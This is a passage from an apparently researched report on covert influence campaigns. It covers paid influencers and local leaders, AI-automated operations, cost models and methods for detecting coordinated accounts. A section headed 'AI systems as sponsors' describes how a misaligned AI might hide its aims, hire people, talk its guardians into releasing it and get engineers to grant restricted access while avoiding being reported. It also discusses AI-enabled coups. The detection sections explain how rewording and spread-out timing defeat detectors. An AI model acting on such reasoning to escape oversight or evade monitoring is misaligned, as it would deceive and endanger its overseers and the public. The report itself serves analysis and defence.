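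*What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026) tested political influencers on young adults in a smaller trial. Chmel and colleagues report that a month of exposure in that trial did not change the students' attitudes. The two trials' results could both be right, because a month allows less time to build trust and a small trial can miss an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

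Creators who turn political also risk losing their audience. *Unexpected Voices* (2026) calls it "actor drift" when people receive political messages from someone they followed for other reasons. Its examples include chefs, whose Instagram posts it analyses from before and after the start of the Israel–Hamas war. According to Chmel and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kim and York found that influencers' most frequent commenters withdrew when the influencers suddenly became political over the war. The trial could not detect such losses because it paid participants to keep watching.

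### When the audience knows about the payment

Many countries require influencers to label paid posts. A 2020 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and colleagues found that disclosing sponsorship made people more likely to recognise a message as advertising and to resist it. Disclosure also lowered their opinion of the brand and made the source seem less credible.

Labels work only if people notice them, and many do not. In a 2017 experiment with Facebook posts, Sophie Boerman and colleagues found that a "sponsored" label made people more distrustful of a celebrity's post and less willing to share it, but few participants noticed the label. Posts on Weibo did better when they featured the sponsor prominently, which suggests that openness need not ruin an advertisement. That result doesn't show that disclosure helps, because companies probably feature themselves where they expect a good reception.

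In a 2013 study that comes closer to the case of a hidden sponsor, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people a political attack ad from an independent group and told some of them who had funded the group. Those who learned about the donors tended to discount the attack. A covert sponsor can therefore benefit from secrecy, at least when its identity would put the audience off.

These experiments compare labelled messages with unlabelled ones. They do not measure what happens when an audience has trusted an influencer for months and then learns from a journalist that a sponsor was paying the influencer throughout. That discovery could do much more damage than a label, because the audience also learns that the influencer deceived them.

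### Paying ordinary people to post

Campaigns also hire people few would call influencers. In October 2020, Anastasia Goodwin, Katie Joseff and Samuel Woolley of the University of Texas at Austin published a study based on interviews with people involved in the United States. They found that political groups were paying people with fewer than 10,000 followers because their audiences saw them as ordinary and trustworthy. The resulting posts were coordinated but looked spontaneous.

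The interviews are good evidence of what campaigns were trying to do, but they can't show whether it worked, and consultants who sell such services have a reason to say it does. In the commercial data, small accounts sold more per follower, which offers some support for the strategy, but buying a shirt from a familiar brand is a much smaller step than changing a vote.

In early 2020, Michael Bloomberg's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination hired hundreds of Californians at $2,500 a month to promote him to their friends by text message and on social media. Twitter then suspended about 70 accounts for posting identical messages in his favour. Bloomberg won about 12% of the vote in California, but he had spent so heavily on ordinary advertising that nobody can tell what the paid promoters contributed. The case shows how easily a paid endorsement stops sounding personal, since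 people given a script and a quota copied the script, as the Moldovan parish channels later did.

Another American group, Turning Point Action, used a marketing firm to pay teenagers in Arizona to post conservative messages before the 2020 general election, many of them with the same wording. The group said the teenagers were expressing sincere beliefs. That may well be true, but readers could not tell that someone had paid for the posts and supplied the text. Facebook later banned the firm.

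Researchers for the Mozilla Foundation reported in 2021 that organisers in Kenya were paying Twitter users roughly $10 to $15 to push political hashtags, with instructions sent through WhatsApp groups. The organisers were paying for volume rather than trust, since they wanted to make a topic trend. One of Tenet Media's commentators was reportedly paid $400,000 a month for a very different service, and neither price is a measure of how many minds a sponsor can change.

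### How far this applies to a priest, doctor or councillor

Followers can easily unfollow an influencer whose new opinions annoy them. Parishioners and patients have fewer alternatives, particularly in a village with one church and one doctor, so they may keep listening. This gives a sponsor more time to repeat the message, but the people who keep listening may not be persuaded.

An influencer's relationship with followers is also mostly one-way. Robert Palmatier, who worked on the Weibo study, explains in *Examining which factors have the biggest impact on influencer marketing effectiveness* (2022) that people feel they are friends with influencers they have never met. A priest, by contrast, has buried his parishioners' parents and can answer their doubts after the service. If closeness explains why small accounts sell more per follower, local leaders should be even more effective. But this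 is an extrapolation, because the smallest account in the fashion company's records had 1,219 followers, about nine times as many as the average Moldovan parish channel.

People expect influencers to advertise and can allow for it even when a post has no label, but they do not expect a doctor to advertise during a consultation. Hidden payment therefore buys more influence from a doctor, but probably harms the doctor more if it is discovered. A medical regulator, a bishop or voters can also remove a local leader from the position that made them worth paying, whereas an influencer who loses one audience can try to build another. Influencer prices of €20 or €60 per post are therefore a poor guide to what a local leader would want to be paid.

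A councillor is more like the political creators in the American trial, while a priest or doctor who seldom mentions politics is more like the mostly apolitical ones. If the comparison holds, a sponsor would do best to ask a priest for very few political messages, since frequent ones would make him sound like a politician and could drive away his most loyal listeners.

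## What AI changes in cost and scale

A sponsor can work out how much it could spend on a priest or doctor before ordinary advertising became the better buy, regardless of what that person would charge. AI changes this calculation by making some of the work almost free, while other costs, such as paying recruits, stay about the same.

### A model of cost and reach

The number of people a campaign moves is the product of five terms:

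people moved = leaders approached × share won × share who relay × audience of each × effect per listener

In the earlier invented example, a sponsor approached 300 leaders and won 10% of them, and each recruit moved 2% of 200 listeners. If half of the 30 recruits relay the message and the rest do nothing, like Father Bicu, the campaign reaches 3,000 people and moves 60.

A mass campaign reaches far more people but persuades a much smaller share of them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of American political video advertisements at $50 per 1,000 views and assumes they durably persuade 0.05% of viewers. At those rates, showing an advertisement to a million people would cost $50,000 and persuade 500 of them, or $100 per person persuaded.

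To move 500 people through leaders, the sponsor would have to approach 2,500 leaders instead of 300. It would match advertising if it could do this for the same $50,000, or $20 per leader. If it approached only 300 leaders, the message would have to move almost 17% of listeners instead of 2%.

Twenty dollars buys far more work from a language model than from a skilled person. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents in computing costs for each conversation between a chatbot and a voter. A sponsor may also have to pay to keep the leaders it recruits. It takes ten approaches to win a recruit, and each recruit moves two people on average (½ × 200 × 2%). If approaching one leader costs a and keeping one who agrees costs k, each person moved costs (10a + k) / 2.

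The table assumes that a day of staff time costs $150, that AI does the same work for $2, and that a paid recruit receives the $1,200 that Bicu reported.

| Who researches and writes to each leader | Payment to each recruit | Cost per person moved |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | None | $750 |
| AI | None | $10 |
| Staff | $1,200 | $1,350 |
| AI | $1,200 | $610 |
| Mass advertising, for comparison | None | $100 |

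AI cuts the cost of the unpaid campaign by a factor of 75, but it cuts the cost of the paid one by only a little more than half. Even if approaching leaders cost nothing, advertising would be cheaper once the sponsor spent more than $200 on each recruit.

The advertising figure is also very uncertain. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts what share of the effect from their survey experiment would carry over to the real world. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and the researchers used the lowest. At the median, advertising would cost about $7 per person moved, and the break-even price for approaching a leader would fall from $20 to about $1.40. Even the unpaid AI campaign in the table would then cost more per person moved than advertising.

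The model multiplies its terms, so the term whose realistic values vary most matters most. The next table changes one term at a time and holds the others at their values in the example where 300 leaders moved 60 people.

| Term | Low value | High value | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share won | 2% | 20% | 12 to 120 |
| Share who relay | 20% | 80% | 24 to 96 |
| Audience of each | 134 | 1,000 | 40 to 300 |
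| Effect per listener | 0.05% | 23% | 1.5 to 690 |

Some of these values come from real cases. About one in five of the potential leaders in the London gyms stayed throughout, and 134 is the average number of subscribers to a Moldovan parish channel. The low effect is the one Chen and colleagues assumed for advertising, and the high one is the difference that a day's teaching for church leaders made to male circumcision in Tanzania. The other values are invented.

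A campaign's total effect depends most on its effect per listener. That depends on how much people trust the leader, what the message is about and what they already think, and a sponsor's software can do little to change any of these. Estimating the total by multiplying averages also overstates the campaign's effect, because the leaders who are easiest to win over tend to have listeners who already agree with the message.

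### Which costs AI reduces

Researching individuals has become much cheaper. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious affairs and once needed many teams of analysts. It is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The unit was monitoring people rather than recruiting them, but a sponsor choosing among 2,500 clergy would want similar files. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the US Senate intelligence committee, also warned that AI tools help foreign actors identify audiences to target (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*).

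AI also makes translation cheaper, as the attempted recruitment in Syria showed, but the savings vary by language. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which uses Mali and Ethiopia as case studies, examines how scarce training data in African languages may limit both what operators can do and what defenders can detect. Communities that speak poorly covered languages may therefore have some protection for now, but weaker tools for detecting a campaign that reaches them.

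AI can produce tailored material in almost any quantity. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 300 false stories in Bengali for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that had lost power.

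Long correspondence costs almost nothing once someone replies, but getting a reply is still expensive. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk with a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost about $3.63 in advertising and $0.05 in computing, so cheaper computing could have lowered the total by at most about 1%. When the researchers offered a dollar for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. A sponsor with a list of names can skip the advertising, but still has to persuade busy people, such as doctors, to answer a stranger.

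AI does little to reduce the cost of meeting people in person, moving money to them and keeping them loyal. The Moldovan organisers flew priests to Moscow, fed them and gave them bank cards. Software can draft the invitation and keep the accounts, but someone still has to host the visitors, and banks still monitor the transfers. Commercial operators also still sell human help. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes an Israeli company that trained government employees in Angola and supervised them as they launched an influence operation.

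In 2024, Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and later joined OpenAI, said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that AI helps operators with volume and translation but not with their main difficulty, distribution. Trusted local leaders are one way to distribute a message. If AI fills every channel with plausible text, the people a community already listens to could become more valuable to a sponsor, and more expensive.

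AI does not remove the risk that someone will reveal the campaign, and that risk grows with the number of leaders approached. If each of 2,500 leaders had an independent 0.1% chance of reporting the approach to a journalist, the chance of at least one report would be about 92% (1 − 0.999<sup>2,500</sup>). With 300 leaders, it would be about 26%. Even when approaching many leaders is cheap, it therefore better suits a sponsor who can survive exposure.

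### The autonomous campaigns of 2026

In September 2026, AI agents appeared to have taken over much of the work in some social media campaigns. An agent is a program built on a language model that can operate software and complete tasks by itself. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of agents built on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then filled them with false posts about politics and current events. Anonymous US officials said this was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

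The journalists called the campaigns crude. The clearest figures come from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), IntelEye's agents published posts both for and against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, before an election. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 of them worked, and that the agents were not very successful at boosting engagement. He denied running an influence campaign and called the work defensive research. That gives him a reason to play down his results, but the failure of about nine in ten accounts suggests that these campaigns still depend heavily on getting past the platforms.

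Anthropic found other operations that ran with little supervision. The Bangladeshi operator's program requested stories in fixed batches, and a second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. In the network that cloned an Iranian activist's account, agents stored their instructions in long-term memory files, so they could keep producing content without a person directing each session.

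All of this automates posting, which was already the cheapest part of an influence operation. The New York Times described agents that create accounts and write posts, but not agents that spend months building a relationship with someone like a mayor. An agent targeting local leaders would need to keep a consistent identity through a long correspondence and judge when to ask for something. The Syrian case shows that a model can do much of this with a human operator in charge. There seems to be no documented case of an agent doing it alone.

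### Whether AI influence operations matter

Some researchers use the term "malicious AI swarm" for a group of agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's reactions with little human direction. They fear that such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like a community's consensus. Mayors and pastors could then mistake that opinion for public demand, much as officials might mistake invented letters for it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) argues that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether these campaigns change public opinion.

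*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study by the network analysis company Graphika, concluded that earlier fears of sophisticated AI-enabled operations were "largely overstated". It reviewed well-known campaigns and found that AI had increased their speed and scale, but their quality stayed low. CopyCop, a Russian operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its operators sometimes left their AI prompts in the published articles. A Chinese network passed off state television reports as independent news but left the broadcaster's logo on some of the pictures. Judging by visible engagement, few ordinary users responded to such campaigns.

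The findings from AI companies mostly agree. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI found it striking that its October 2026 cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Darren Linvill told NPR that the Russian staff had used AI to do less work, and that this helped get them caught. Many of Anthropic's cases reached few real people. They include an operation promoting Kenya's government, which the company placed in the lowest Breakout category, and the 70 fake news sites, which it placed in the second lowest.

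However, these cases are a biased sample. Anthropic often detects an operation while its operators are still building it, and it shut several down before they found an audience, which partly explains their small reach. Investigators catch careless operators more easily than careful ones, and an operator who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with an AI company. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also published their study in November 2025, nearly a year before OpenAI revealed that editors at several real outlets had accepted articles that Iranian operators had polished with ChatGPT.

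Operators' own statistics are no more reliable. Anthropic describes a platform that used census and voter data to profile all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and ran about a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic linked it to a company in Istanbul. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official, but it also let users set how many artificial views each target should receive, so a client could easily have paid for views from bots.

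The best new evidence that an operation can have a large effect measures what people talk about rather than what they believe. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill and Patrick Warren explain their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that pays influencers to spread invented stories. They followed 11 false stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, over a year and a half. Each contained a word that people had hardly ever used about him before, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". They estimated each story's share of the conversation by counting how many of the X posts that mentioned Zelenskyy also contained that word. In the week after a story appeared, it made up about 8% of all posts about him on average.

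That is a large share for a made-up story, but the count includes people who mocked or corrected it. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which had probably spread further than most. Linvill argues that changing the conversation can matter as much as changing minds, because politicians may take what they see online for public opinion. Some politicians also pass such stories on. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the US vice president, JD Vance, repeated one of the network's made-up stories.

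Storm-1516 reached people through influencers with real followings, and the Iranian operators reached them through real editors. Both cases support Nimmo's view that distribution is the harder part. The sceptics are right about fake accounts, which usually attract very few people even when AI writes their posts well. But those small audiences are much weaker evidence about campaigns that use an intermediary's existing audience, and nearly all public research on AI-enabled operations concerns fake accounts and websites.

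Chatbots may be turning into intermediaries themselves. In October 2026 a fake video, probably AI-generated and linked to Russia, accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. The sponsor did not have to recruit anyone, and a voter who distrusts anonymous posts may trust an assistant that has answered many ordinary questions correctly.

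### AI systems as sponsors

Some researchers fear that an AI system, or a small group in control of one, could use human intermediaries to take power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of this concern in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed social manipulation among six abilities that would give a superhuman AI a decisive advantage. With it, the system could recruit human supporters, talk its guardians into releasing it, and persuade governments and organisations to serve its aims. In his main scenario, the system hides those aims until it no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

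The argument holds only if the system has goals its developers did not intend and needs people for things it cannot do itself. It must also be able to win over enough people without its overseers noticing, and the people it wins over must be able to give it control that others can't take back.

People chose the aims in every known influence operation, including those in which AI agents did most of the work, so these cases don't support the claim about goals. Anthropic reports much the same about hacking, where operators delegated long stretches of an attack to AI but still tended to choose the targets and review the results themselves. This evidence shows how people use AI now, but it cannot rule out a system that pursues its own aims.

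To get people to share its goals, an AI system would probably have to be much more persuasive than experiments have found. A conversation with a chatbot shifts opinions by several points, and most of the change fades within months. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can persuade a stranger to take a serious personal risk. But the system might not need to persuade people if it could hire them. The researchers whom "Mia Clark" hired in Latin America worked in good faith for an employer who did not exist. An AI with money and a plausible company name could hire people in the same way, and they would not have to agree with its goals or know that it was an AI.

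Approaching more people makes secrecy harder to keep. Suppose an AI asks 50 engineers for access to a restricted system and needs only one to agree. If each has a 2% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is about 64% (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>). But if each also has a 10% chance of reporting the request, somebody will almost certainly report it (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 99.5%). The AI could still succeed if an engineer agrees before anyone reports it. An AI that needs several people to act together is much worse off, because each additional person it needs lowers its chance of success and raises its risk of exposure.

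The claim about lasting control applies least well to local leaders. Three hundred priests can shift some votes, but they cannot give anyone control of an army, a bank or a data centre, and their parishioners can change their minds at the next election. An AI system seeking power would get more from a few officials, officers or engineers with special access. Local leaders could still help it indirectly, for example by turning a community against a law that would restrict AI.

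A small group that controls an AI system avoids several of these difficulties, because its members already have bank accounts, legal identities and friends in office. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that can do their work and are loyal to one leader, or secretly loyal to someone else, would remove that check.

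The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to a covert campaign. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked GoLaxy's files, and a sponsor that replaces its analysts and writers with software has fewer employees who might do the same. By this reasoning, though, human intermediaries also become less important eventually. A group whose AI systems can run government ministries has little need for the clergy, except perhaps to keep people calm. Intermediaries matter most before then, while the group still needs votes, permits and public tolerance.

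*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a danger that could arise without anyone planning it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation, and that this dependence will weaken as AI takes over more of the work. If thousands of pastors drafted their sermons with the same few models, the models' tendencies could shape what congregations hear, even if no one intended it. Defences against covert campaigns would do little to prevent this, because there would be no hidden sponsor to expose.

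### Manipulation in companies' safety frameworks

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model reaches a given level, but the companies disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and the company rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues object that this rating relied mainly on people's judgements of how persuasive a message seemed, which rarely match how much it changes minds. They add that most tests ignore the cost of getting anyone to read the message.

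OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models in the May 2025 version of its policy, but said researchers did not yet understand this ability well enough to base commitments on it.

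Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The code refers to manipulation that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A village priest fits neither category, although 300 priests together may reach a large population. A company that tests its models only on members of the public, or only on simulated ministers, could easily overlook a campaign that works through local intermediaries.

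Tests that use one model to persuade another are cheap to run but hard to interpret. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes experiments in which a language model tried over several rounds to move a simulated voter towards a randomly chosen position. Nearly all the models tested succeeded more than half the time, and the more capable ones tended to do better. But OpenAI's o4-mini played the voter in every conversation, and unlike a real voter, it has no neighbours or party to influence it and no reason to end the conversation. A more relevant test would measure whether real professionals reply to an unexpected message and go on to repeat its claims.

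A company's framework also covers only its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic can close the accounts of operators they catch, but the agents The New York Times described ran on downloaded models, and in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards.

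## Detecting a campaign from text, timing and AI logs

Most investigations of covert campaigns start with what the campaign publishes. Platforms and researchers have workable methods for finding coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts that hide who runs them act together to mislead. These methods, developed on networks of fake accounts, work less well on a few hundred real priests and doctors who address their own audiences in their own words.

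### How researchers find coordinated accounts

Someone who runs fifty accounts tends to make them share the same things at about the same times. Researchers therefore list what each account shared, measure how much each pair of accounts has in common, and draw a network that links the pairs with the most overlap. Dense clusters in this network may be coordinated groups.

In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) built a version of this method that uses reposts, hashtags and web links. Rare items count for more than popular ones. If there are N accounts and n<sub>j</sub> of them used item j, the item's weight is ln(1 + N/n<sub>j</sub>). Among 1,000 accounts, a link shared by 500 has a weight of 1.1, and one shared by five has a weight of 5.3. Each account has a list with one number per item, which is the item's weight multiplied by the number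 of times the account used it. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 0 if they have no items in common and 1 if their lists are proportional.

High similarity can still mislead, because busy accounts overlap by chance. To estimate how much overlap to expect, Silva and colleagues reassigned items at random while roughly preserving each account's activity and each item's popularity. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the random reassignments produced a similarity that high for the less active pair, but more than 90% did for the busier pair, so the busier pair's overlap could be explained by chance.

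Other teams use different indicators and clustering methods. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) applies the Louvain method, which groups accounts that have more ties to one another than chance would predict. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compares accounts by reposts, hashtags, links, wording and images. After the researchers removed the weaker ties, only reposts and wording still linked accounts, and the wording clusters came from templates that many accounts had pasted.

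Silva and colleagues tested eight variants of their method on nine operations that a platform had already identified. They scored each variant by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The best variant averaged about 0.75, but its results ranged from 1.00 (a perfect ranking) on a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 on an Iranian one, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

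These scores also leave out accounts with fewer than ten relevant posts. About half of the nine operations' 9,822 accounts did not have enough shared material to be included. A priest who posts one political message a month would also be left out.

### Why real intermediaries are harder to find

Recruited leaders lack many of the features that reveal fake accounts. A priest's account may be ten years old, with his own photograph and followers who know him. Priests have good reasons to post the same material, such as feast-day notices, charity appeals and letters from the bishop, so a high overlap between their accounts is normal. If he puts the sponsor's message into his own words in a sermon, there may be no post to compare. Anyone studying public posts also can't see the sponsor's approach to him by email or over lunch.

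An intermediary may also be influenced without repeating anything. In the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, only 4.9% of the first AI agent's explanations restated a claim from the comments that had shifted its stance. When its explanation restated nothing, its stance had still shifted almost as far. People may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that influence always leaves matching text.

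An alternative is to compare people's behavior with their own past behavior. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) does this with accounts, partly because coordinated accounts now vary their posting times and imitate the language of genuine communities. A doctor who has posted about diet for years and suddenly writes every day about a treaty would stand out. But honest people also become more political before an election, and a patient sponsor can ask for a gradual change. The Moldovan church network moved over several months from quizzes, contests and parish news to urgent election messages.

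### Repeated text

Repetition is the easiest signal to check, and it exposed much of the Moldovan network. Besides the 39 parish channels that carried the same message on 18 September 2025, DFRLab connected 67 channels on seven platforms. TikTok accounts in the names of different dioceses had almost identical descriptions and sent followers to the same website. Five diocesan Telegram channels appeared on the same day in October 2024, shortly before the referendum.

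All this points to a common source but doesn't identify it. A church can properly have one press office write for every parish, and Archbishop Marchel told Reuters that the channels were a local initiative by the Moldovan church. The evidence of a Russian connection came from data Reuters obtained from a closed chat attached to Salt and Light, the channel that most of the parishes reposted. The chat's members included a United Russia politician who had accompanied the priests in Russia, and two people from his team.

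A repeated name can be as revealing as repeated text. In a case from early 2026, OpenAI found 53 online articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, many of them on African news sites. Checks that any editor could have made before publishing found no record of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database, and matched his photograph to the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

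### Timing

On 11 September 2025, a group of apparently independent news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The sites belonged to the network of about 70 that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, the French advertising agency. Anthropic found the agency's account through its wider investigations in the region, and treated the timing of the articles as a sign of coordination.

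The operators had used Claude to adjust the tone of each article for a different regional audience, but the rest of the network was much less varied. They had registered the web addresses from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted all the sites on shared infrastructure, which let investigators tie the sites to a single operator. Each site had invented journalists and a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts posted comments, and most of them were created in June and July 2025, when the sites were also new.

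The network published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of them supporting its government's position. The evidence linked the sites to one another and to the agency, but Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned the articles. It suspected that at least one client had a stake in the conflict, but found no evidence that a government had directed the articles.

Honest outlets that subscribe to the same news agency can publish a story almost simultaneously, so a gap of three minutes doesn't prove coordination. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected over a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. When one of these channels forwarded another's post, it did so within about two minutes in a tenth of cases and within about two hours in half.

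Timing is more convincing alongside other evidence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of X accounts that quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. OpenAI then checked every account that had quoted it. All of them were months old and had few or no followers, which suggested a single operation. The same check would miss a recruited priest, whose account is old and whose followers are real.

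### The same unusual claim from unconnected people

Investigators can also look for several leaders with no known connection who suddenly take up the same odd claim. Linvill and Warren similarly tracked false stories about Zelenskyy through unusual words such as "yacht". The rarer the claim, the less likely that people came up with it separately.

Suppose 50 priests have no contact with one another, and each has a 0.1% chance of making a particular strange claim about a treaty in a given month. The chance that at least three of them make it in the same month is about 1 in 50,000. But if a popular television programme has just aired the claim, raising each priest's chance to 10%, the chance that at least three repeat it is about 89%. An investigator therefore has to rule out public sources, such as a broadcast, a bishop's letter or a professional newsletter, before suspecting a private one.

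Searching widely can also produce false alarms. Someone who checks 50,000 equally unlikely claims should expect to find about one such coincidence every month, even if no campaign exists. It is safer to choose a claim first, such as one that has already appeared in a known operation, and then look for people who repeat it. There seems to be no published test of this method on clergy, doctors or councillors, so its error rates are unknown.

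### What happens when a campaign rewords its message

Researchers rarely know for certain which real accounts belong to a campaign, which makes detectors hard to test. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by writing campaigns with a language model and adding them to the real Telegram data, without posting anything online. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, which published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and between one and four posts that pushed a fictional story.

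| What the detector compares | AUC in a favourable case | AUC in a harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy one text | 0.36 to 0.53 when each channel rewords it |
| Shared links | 1.00 when posts carry the same link | No better than chance without links |
| Posting times | 0.95 to 0.97 when channels post within five minutes | 0.42 to 0.54 when posts are spread over six hours |
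| Overlapping words and phrases | 0.86 to 0.93 for reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.74 to 0.80 for vague stories without them |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87 to 0.94 with one vague post a day |

The detector for meaning uses a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share no words. It matches two posts if their lists are close enough and they appeared within six hours of each other. The method also works across languages, finding campaigns that mixed Russian and English as easily as those in one language.

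The method did much worse on quiet campaigns than an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94 suggests. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Most of the others were ordinary channels that resembled one another even more closely than the campaign's channels did. No campaign in this test was nearly as quiet as a priest who mentions a treaty twice a year.

Catching more of the quiet channels means accepting more false alarms. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the detector to find 80% of the campaign's channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels in the tests with four campaign posts a day. In the hardest quiet test, where each channel restated a vague claim in its own style, it wrongly flagged 16.6%. These errors fell on some communities much more than others. The detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and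 Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector for overlapping words flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during the war with Iran. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the Israeli percentages are rough, but it is clear enough that these errors generally happen because channels that relay the same sources look coordinated.

Clergy and doctors would probably have the same problem. In an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), varied online discussion typically scored 0.2 to 0.3 for similarity of meaning, but a small Reddit forum on military affairs scored 0.51 to 0.62. Its members were specialists who used the same vocabulary without coordinating, as priests do when they preach on the same reading on the same Sunday.

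Detectors can also flag people whom a campaign has persuaded but who aren't part of it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran some campaigns in a simulation where AI agents also operated the ordinary channels. In each run where ordinary channels could see a reworded campaign, 15 of them picked up its story, and the detector flagged 11 of those 15. This is weak evidence of the problem, because the detector also flagged more than half of all the ordinary channels. The AI agents wrote so much alike that their channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real channels are. Real communities could become harder to search for the same reason if more parishes and clinics draft their posts with the same few chatbots.

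Detecting AI-written text would not identify recruits, because a recruited priest may write every word himself and an honest one may use a chatbot to polish his newsletter. In the Telegram study, software could usually tell the simulated posts from real ones by the same channels, with an AUC of 0.96. But operators edit their drafts. OpenAI found an article on a Ghanaian news site from which someone had removed the dashes typical of ChatGPT, leaving a garbled sentence.

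### What AI companies can see

An AI company can catch a campaign during its planning, before a social media platform has any posts to examine. It can also use its logs to prove connections that researchers could only suspect from public posts. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven posts with a single prompt. Six of them appeared on six different X accounts. OpenAI could see that one user had requested them all, while an outside researcher would have seen differently worded posts from accounts with no declared connection. The most popular post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers, so the size of the existing audience probably mattered more than the text.

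Anthropic also linked the operators behind the cloned Iranian activist's account, who shared no account infrastructure but all used the same set of instructions. Operators sometimes reveal their intentions too. The man who generated false stories for rural Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Others had chatbots polish their progress reports, and NPR reports that such updates in the Dark Clark case provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

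This kind of access could be particularly useful against a campaign aimed at local leaders. Each of 300 priests sees only the letter addressed to him, but a company whose model wrote all 300 has them in one place. A charity might write to 300 priests in the same way, so the company would also need signs of deception, such as instructions to invent a sender or hide the sponsor.

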